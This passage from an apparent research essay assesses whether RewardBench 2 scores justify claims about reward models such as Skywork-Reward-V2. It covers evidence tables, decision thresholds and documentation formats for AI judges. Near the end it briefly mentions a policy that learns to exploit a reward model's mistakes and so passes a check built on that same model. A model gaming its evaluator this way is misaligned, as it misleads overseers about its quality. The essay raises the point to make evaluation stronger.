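Some users want things that the benchmark doesn't test, such as answers that fit their own tastes. If the score is unrelated to those things, choosing a reward model by score serves these users no better than choosing one at random, and if the relation is negative, it serves them worse.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results suggest this could happen with gender stereotypes. The correlation of −0.37 implies that a reward model one standard deviation above average on the first RewardBench tends to be 0.37 standard deviations below average at avoiding these stereotypes. The 95% interval, from about −0.67 to 0.04, just includes zero.

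These results are also for reward models, but users interact only with the policies trained with them. Neither Malik and colleagues' general tests nor Frick and colleagues' pooled votes can show whether a higher-scoring reward model made the chatbot worse for some groups. To find out, researchers would have to train policies with reward models from different parts of the ranking and have people from each group try those policies.

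The number of developers who follow the same leaderboard also matters. If a dozen companies train with the same top-ranked reward model, a user it serves badly may find the same problem in all of those companies' chatbots.

### How strong the evidence has to be

A developer deciding whether to adopt a reward model can make two mistakes. False acceptance means adopting one that makes things worse, and false rejection means turning down one that would have helped. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model would help, $A$ the cost of false acceptance and $R$ the cost of false rejection, then accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$ and rejecting has an expected cost of $pR$. Accepting is better when

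$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

Two hypothetical decisions differ in how much harm a wrong choice could do. In the first, a company already uses the second-ranked model on RewardBench 2 for best-of-N sampling in a writing tool and could switch to the top-ranked one. If the top-ranked model turns out to be worse, users get slightly weaker drafts until the company switches back. In the second, a company could use the top-ranked model to train a policy to refuse dangerous requests. A mistake there could remain unnoticed in the policy's parameters until the policy helps somebody with a weapon.

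| Decision | Cost of false acceptance | Cost of false rejection | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N for a writing tool | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Safety training | 48 | 2 | 96% |

For the writing tool, the benchmark is enough to justify switching reward models. The best-of-16 study implies that a reward model with a 2-point lead has about a 60% chance of giving better results. That would be weak evidence for a scientific claim, but it is well above the 33% threshold for switching. Switching would still make sense even if the chance were only 50% for the company's own policy.

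For safety training, the same score isn't nearly enough. The leader's 96.7 on the Safety domain is the percentage of items on which the model agreed with the answer key. It doesn't show that the model clears the 96% bar, which applies to the chance that training with it will produce a safe policy. Malik and colleagues' experiments don't estimate that chance.

Suppose the company puts the chance that the reward model is good at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. It could then train a policy in a trial run and have testers try to get dangerous answers out of it. If a policy from a good reward model would pass 95% of the time and one from a bad reward model 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, which gives 38 to 1. That is a probability of about 97%, which is just enough. The company could also reduce the harm from mistakes, for example by releasing the policy to a few users first and keeping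 the old one ready. If that cut the loss from false acceptance from 48 to 6, a probability of 75% would be enough.

The stakes depend more on the task than on the method. Using best-of-N to choose between answers about drug doses would require strong evidence, much more than using RLHF only to make a chatbot more concise.

An average can also hide a weakness that matters for a decision. Messick raised this problem with a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, where a high total can hide the lack of a skill the course requires. He suggested considering a minimum score for each skill. Among the 21 models in Malik and colleagues' table of top performers, only the leader and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks fifth, would meet a minimum of 60 on precise instructions. The margin in that domain is about 7 points, so a model just below the minimum is worth retesting before a developer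 rejects it.

The losses in the formula often fall on different people. A false rejection delays the company and makes it search further, while most of the harm from a false acceptance in safety training falls on outsiders. If the company counted only 4 of the 48 units of harm as its own, it would go ahead at 67%. Someone outside the company should therefore help set the values for these losses.

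## A validity argument worked through for one reward model

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. People could use that score to support at least three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The ranking claim: the model usually picks the best answer on items like those in the benchmark.
- The best-of-N claim: the model is a good choice for picking among a policy's sampled answers.
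- The alignment claim: the model judges answers in an aligned way.

The ranking claim needs only the domain, scoring and generalization inferences. The best-of-N claim also needs extrapolation and decision, but not necessarily explanation. The alignment claim needs every inference from domain to extrapolation, and its domain is much broader.

### The evidence for each inference

A dagger (†) marks evidence from other reward models, which may not carry over to this one.

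| Inference | Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The items call for the kind of judgment that the claim mentions | About 70% of the prompts come from real users, and most items have clear grounds for the better answer | No disputed questions, long conversations or languages other than English | Holds for the ranking claim, fails for the alignment claim |
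| Scoring | The key marks the better answer | People checked every Math item | Land and Bikel flagged 139 keys, and the model agrees with suspect keys unusually often | Doubtful by a few points |
| Generalization | New items would give about the same score | The margin of error is ±2.1, and the model also leads open reward models on six other benchmarks | Zang and colleagues found lower confidence after six of ten changes in wording; paraphrasing cost another model 5 to 12 points† | Holds roughly, but not for a 2-point lead |
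| Explanation | The model ranks answers higher because they are better | It scores 86.5% on RM-Bench even when style favours the wrong answer | Fein and colleagues found that a user's wrong suggestion changed 30.8% of its correct choices | Fails in part |
| Extrapolation | The model judges equally well in use | Its developers report good best-of-N results; benchmark scores and best-of-16 results correlate at 0.87† | It did poorly on personal fit in Ma and colleagues' tests; high scorers trained poor policies with PPO† | Holds for best-of-N on checkable tasks, unproven for RLHF |
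| Decision | Choosing this model beats the alternatives | The top scorer of 17 was the best choice for best-of-16† | A reasoning model from 2025 beats it on hard items about reasoning and code | Holds when mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |

### The ranking claim

Scoring is the weakest inference here. Suppose that 5% of the keys outside the Ties domain are plainly wrong, and that the model's choices match 78% of them, as they did with suspect keys across four benchmarks. The model would then have gained 3.9 points for wrong choices and lost at most 1.1 points for right ones. Correcting the keys would lower its average over the five domains from 84.7 to about 81 or 82, still far above chance.

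The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that on English prompts like these the model picks the answer with the best grounds about four times in five. It does so about two times in three when the prompts test following precise instructions, and nearly always when they test staying on topic.

The scores do not support the claim that Skywork's model judges better than the runner-up, Contextual AI's LMUnit. Almost all of its 2.0-point lead comes from the 160 prompts in the precise instruction following domain, where Skywork's model scores 66.3 and LMUnit 54.4. Without that domain, Malik and colleagues' figures give Skywork's model an average of 87.7 and LMUnit 87.6. The domain also has the largest share of suspect answer keys.

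Of the useful studies, rechecking the items Land and Bikel flagged would take the least work. They flagged 23 on precise instructions, 37 on factuality, 13 on maths, 24 on safety and 42 on focus. The 23 on precise instructions should come first, because the lead in that domain is only about 19 items. The audit covered 1,373 of the 1,763 prompts outside Ties, so screening the rest might add about 40 flagged items.

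The reviewers would need tools such as written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking preference data while developing the Skywork models. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their corrections raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had all three tools, the gain was 3.2 points.

A second check, which needs no reviewers, is to run another reward model on the 139 flagged prompts. Liu and colleagues trained six others on the same 26 million preference pairs, so if test items leaked into those pairs, all seven models had the same exposure. The fairest comparison is with the model built on Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the leader and averages 79.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with the leader's 85.8. Scoring all four answers to each prompt takes only 556 scores per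 model. If the Qwen version also agreed with most of the suspect keys, the shared data would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be something specific to the leader, although one base model may also memorize more than another.

### The best-of-N claim

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the checkable tasks from Preference Proxy Evaluations, where it had to choose among sampled answers. On all five tasks, its results kept improving as the number of answers rose, and were better than those of the earlier reward models in the comparison. This is direct evidence for the claim, but the model's own developers ran the test, and the test items are public.

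Ma and colleagues' test of personal fit gave less encouraging results. Choosing with the model was better than using no reward model, but the model ranked fifth of the six.

A good choice also has to be good compared with what else is available. Liu and colleagues' results on JudgeBench include o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| JudgeBench category | Skywork's model | o3-mini at high effort |
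|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.6 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Maths | 89.3 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 78.6 | 100.0 |

Skywork's model clearly leads only in knowledge, where Land and Bikel flagged 14% of the keys, the highest share in JudgeBench. Some of that lead may come from agreeing with wrong keys. A developer choosing among pieces of code would probably do better with a reasoning model, and those available in late 2026 are much stronger than o3-mini. But they cost more to run than an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs one number, which matters when every user request requires 16 judgments.

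The argument supports only the conclusion that, for English questions with checkable answers, using this model to choose among sampled answers gives better results than taking a single sample, and probably better results than choosing with an older open reward model.

The weakest inference is extrapolation to a developer's own policy and prompts. The correlation of 0.87 comes from one small policy, so it says little about how this model would do with a much stronger one. The cheapest remedy is a trial on the developer's own task:

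1. Sample 16 answers to each of about 800 real prompts.
2. Have Skywork's model and the best alternative each pick one.
3. Where the picks differ, show people both answers without saying which model picked which, and ask which is better.

If the picks differ on half of the prompts, the trial gives 400 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is enough to detect a 60–40 preference almost every time, but a 55–45 preference only about half the time. If a program can check the answers, the trial needs no human judges.

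### The alignment claim

This claim fails as it stands. Domain is its weakest inference, because RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, which is only one meaning of "aligned".

Another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, provides some evidence on preferences. The model agrees with 77.3% of its human votes, compared with 70.6% for the Qwen3-8B version and 59% to 64% for the older open reward models in Liu and colleagues' table. Individual votes are noisy, so a result this far above the others could reflect unusually good training data or an overlap with public voting data. In either case, the result only measures agreement with the preferences of people who visit one website.

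There is direct evidence for and against the explanation inference. On RM-Bench, the model picks the correct answer 97.0% of the time when style favours it, 95.0% when the styles match and 86.5% when style favours the wrong answer. The gap of 10.5 points between the easiest and hardest comparisons is less than half that of the Qwen3-8B version, which suggests a weaker style bias. But many of RM-Bench's suspect keys favour plain answers, so the 86.5% may be too high. The model's response to wrong suggestions from users is a more serious problem, because real users often include their own guesses. The model outputs no reasoning, so its spurious correctness can't be measured the way Lai and colleagues measured it for generative reward models.

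The argument supports only the claims that the model usually prefers the better-grounded answer in English and closely follows one set of rules about refusals. These findings are useful but don't amount to aligned judgment.

To strengthen the claim, someone would have to choose one meaning of "aligned" and test it. If it means agreement with people, researchers could show disputed pairs of answers to several named groups and compare each group's choices with the model's. Four hundred judgments per group would measure agreement to within about 5 percentage points, so a study of four groups would need 1,600. If "aligned" means following a company's principles, the company would need test items for each principle, with answer keys written by people who know how to apply them.

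### A one-page report

A developer who sees 84.1 on a leaderboard won't read an argument of this length. The essentials fit on one page if each page covers a single claim. Here is the page for the best-of-N claim:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 26 million pairs (not the experimental "40M" version) |
| Score | 84.1 ± 2.1 under the official rule; lowest domain 66.3 (precise instructions), highest 98.4 (Focus) |
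| Claim | Choosing with this model gives better answers than taking a single sample |
| Intended use | English questions with checkable answers, where mistakes are easy to notice and reverse |
| Evidence on this model | The developers' best-of-N tests on five tasks; outside test of personal fit, where it came fifth of six |
| Evidence from other models | A correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, for one small policy |
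| Known faults | 139 suspect keys; unusually high agreement with suspect keys; training data not public |
| Alternatives | Better than older open reward models; worse than o3-mini on reasoning and code |
| Weakest inference | Extrapolation to a new policy and new prompts |
| Next study | 400 blind comparisons on the developer's own prompts |
| Not supported | A real lead over the runner-up; use in RLHF; safety decisions; other languages; aligned judgment |
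| Review when | The model, the policy or the answer key changes |

No single group could fill in the whole page. The benchmark's builders know the margin of error and the faults in the answer key, the model's developers know what went into the training data, and only the person choosing a reward model knows the intended use. A leaderboard could fill in the lines about the score and known faults automatically and leave the intended use blank, which would at least remind readers to fill it in themselves.

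The "Not supported" line is the most likely to cause arguments, because developers have little reason to advertise it. It would also do the most to stop readers from treating a ranking score as evidence of alignment.

### Published formats

Other researchers have proposed ways to document AI judges. Most of these proposals cover general language models used as judges, so they only partly apply to a scalar reward model.

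Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer the most complete set of questions. (LLJ stands for "LLM as judge".) They drew on measurement theory and on research into summarization, safety and data labelling to write 45 questions, grouped into five cards:

- Context covers the task, its risks, the audience and the background of the people running the evaluation.
- Evaluation Criteria covers what the judge should measure, what the criteria miss and whose values they contain.
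- Prototyping covers the pilot study, including which models and prompts the team tried and when it decided to stop.
- Pipeline covers the exact model version, prompt, scoring method and cost.
- Evaluation covers the evidence of validity, the limits of the results and the harm that wrong results could do.

The cards are better than the one-page report at bringing out value judgments. Their questions include whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all and how the method's social effects compare with those of alternatives. But only a few of the 45 questions are about evidence of validity. A team could answer those by reporting a correlation with human ratings, although Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this covers only one aspect of validity. The cards also have no place to state which inference is weakest.

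*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) requires measurements instead of written answers. Dark current is the small signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness. A judge's dark current is how often it prefers one of two answers when both are blank or identical. Llama-3.1-8B preferred one in 67% of 120 trials, while two larger Qwen models never did.

Their datasheet also includes a quality ladder. For each of ten tasks, they list five required elements and write answers that contain more and more of them, so the better answer in each pair is known in advance. They also write pairs of answers that contain the same elements in different words. Llama always chose a winner in these equal pairs. In 97% of them, it chose the same position, first or second, after the answers were swapped, so its choices had almost nothing to do with the answers themselves.

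Telling a judge to declare more ties doesn't make it better at detecting differences. Qwen2.5-32B gave a preference in 26% of trials on equal pairs, and stricter instructions cut this to zero. But they also cut its detection rate for one-element differences from 94% to 50%, because it called the other half ties.

Skywork's model is also based on Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't share these faults. It scores each answer separately, so an answer's position can't affect its score, and identical answers get identical scores. However, two equally good answers with different wording will almost always get slightly different scores. By Usami and colleagues' definition, the model would therefore show a false preference on nearly every equal pair unless differences below a set margin counted as ties. The quality ladder would be more informative because it would show how large a real difference in quality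 has to be before the model reliably detects it.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) is a guide for policymakers based on Salaudeen and colleagues' work. It reduces validation to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It also separates claims about things people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from claims about constructs. Of the three claims about Skywork's model, only the alignment claim concerns a construct, so a policymaker could see without statistics that it needs more evidence. The guide doesn't require developers to publish anything in particular.

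A more technical proposal, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi et al., 2026), uses a statistical model of graded ratings to measure how stable a judge's ratings are when its prompt changes and how well they match people's. A scalar reward model has no judging instructions to vary, so the nearest equivalent would be to reword the user's question.

| Format | Written for | Main requirement | Main gap for reward models |
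|---|---|---|---|
| LLJ Cards | Teams that use a language model as a judge | Written answers to 45 questions | No ranking of weak points |
| Dark Current datasheet | Researchers testing a judge | About 540 judgments on constructed pairs | No link to results in use |
| Stanford HAI's guide | Policymakers | Comparing the claim with the test | No standard set of evidence |
| Item response diagnosis | Researchers testing a judge | Ratings under varied prompts, plus human ratings | Assumes a judge with instructions |
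| One-page report | Developers choosing a reward model | One claim, its evidence and its weakest inference | Depends on others to run the studies |

These formats work best together. A company could use LLJ Cards to plan an evaluation, run a quality ladder, and put the result on the one-page report as evidence about its model.

### Does validation cost too much?

Reward models go out of date quickly, so a thorough study could take longer than the model's useful life. Full validation for RLHF would be especially demanding because it would take dozens of training runs, and the results might not apply to the next generation of policies.

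This is a good argument against demanding every possible study for every model, but not against the small studies described above. Rechecking 139 answer keys takes little work compared with building 26 million preference pairs. Computing time can be short too. In a revised version of their study, Usami and colleagues tested judges on 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, with six judgments per prompt. The 612 judgments took under 5 minutes for one judge on a consumer graphics card and about 14 minutes for another on an Apple computer.

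Much of the evidence also remains useful for later models. Correcting the answer key makes the scores of all reward models tested afterwards more accurate. A benchmark's maintainers can also repeat Land and Bikel's audit as results for stronger models come in, without rerunning the old models. The studies that go out of date are mostly those of a particular reward model with a particular policy, and the developer who plans to use that combination should pay for them.

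Savings from automated judging can also be smaller than they look. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 position paper, lists the cost-effectiveness of language model judges among four assumptions that deserve more scrutiny. A fair comparison with human judges would include the cost of checking the automated judge and repairing the damage from its errors.

The objection is strongest for the alignment claim, which would need evidence about many groups, languages and kinds of request. Few developers could afford to collect that evidence, but most don't need the claim. A company that wants better answers to maths questions, for example, can rely on the best-of-N claim alone.

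### Benchmarks that only guide development

Another objection is that a benchmark used only to guide development doesn't need this much evidence. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* makes the best case for this view. It draws on Michael Scriven's 1967 distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are making it, and summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished thing is good enough. A benchmark can be useful for formative evaluation without being adequate for summative evaluation.

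A benchmark used as a compass only has to show which of two versions is better. If every score is 10 points too high, the order stays the same. Koyejo gives the stable ranking of models on ImageNet as an example.

The consequences of error also differ. A developer who follows a misleading score may waste a training run. If a misleading score helps a faulty product reach the public, it can harm people who had no part in the decision. Koyejo adds that a company can try a system out before committing to it, while a regulator often can't, and has to deal with companies that optimize for whatever standard it sets. A minimum RewardBench 2 score would therefore be a bad legal requirement for reward models, even if the benchmark is useful to the people who train them.

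Koyejo is right that formative use needs less evidence about the level of the score, but it still needs evidence that a higher score goes with better results. For RewardBench 2, that evidence is mixed. Among Malik and colleagues' matched reward models, higher scores went with better results for best-of-16 sampling but not for PPO. A team that chose its training data by the average score alone would also have lost accuracy on Factuality.

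Developers can check this with little extra work if they have kept earlier versions of their reward model. They can sample one set of answers from the policy, use each version to select from them, and compare how the versions rank by their results with how they rank by benchmark score. With ten versions, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The other difficulty is migration, Koyejo's term for taking a score produced for one purpose and using it for another. Reward model scores are especially prone to this. A score that helped Skywork's engineers compare versions becomes a leaderboard entry, and another company reads the entry as a recommendation and uses the reward model to train a chatbot for the public. Koyejo points out that development errors reach users only if the final check before release misses them. That protection is weak if the company uses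 the same reward model for the final check, since a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would pass.

During development, the page needs only the lines for the score, the known faults and the unsupported claims. The developer should complete the rest before publishing the score, because other people may then rely on it.
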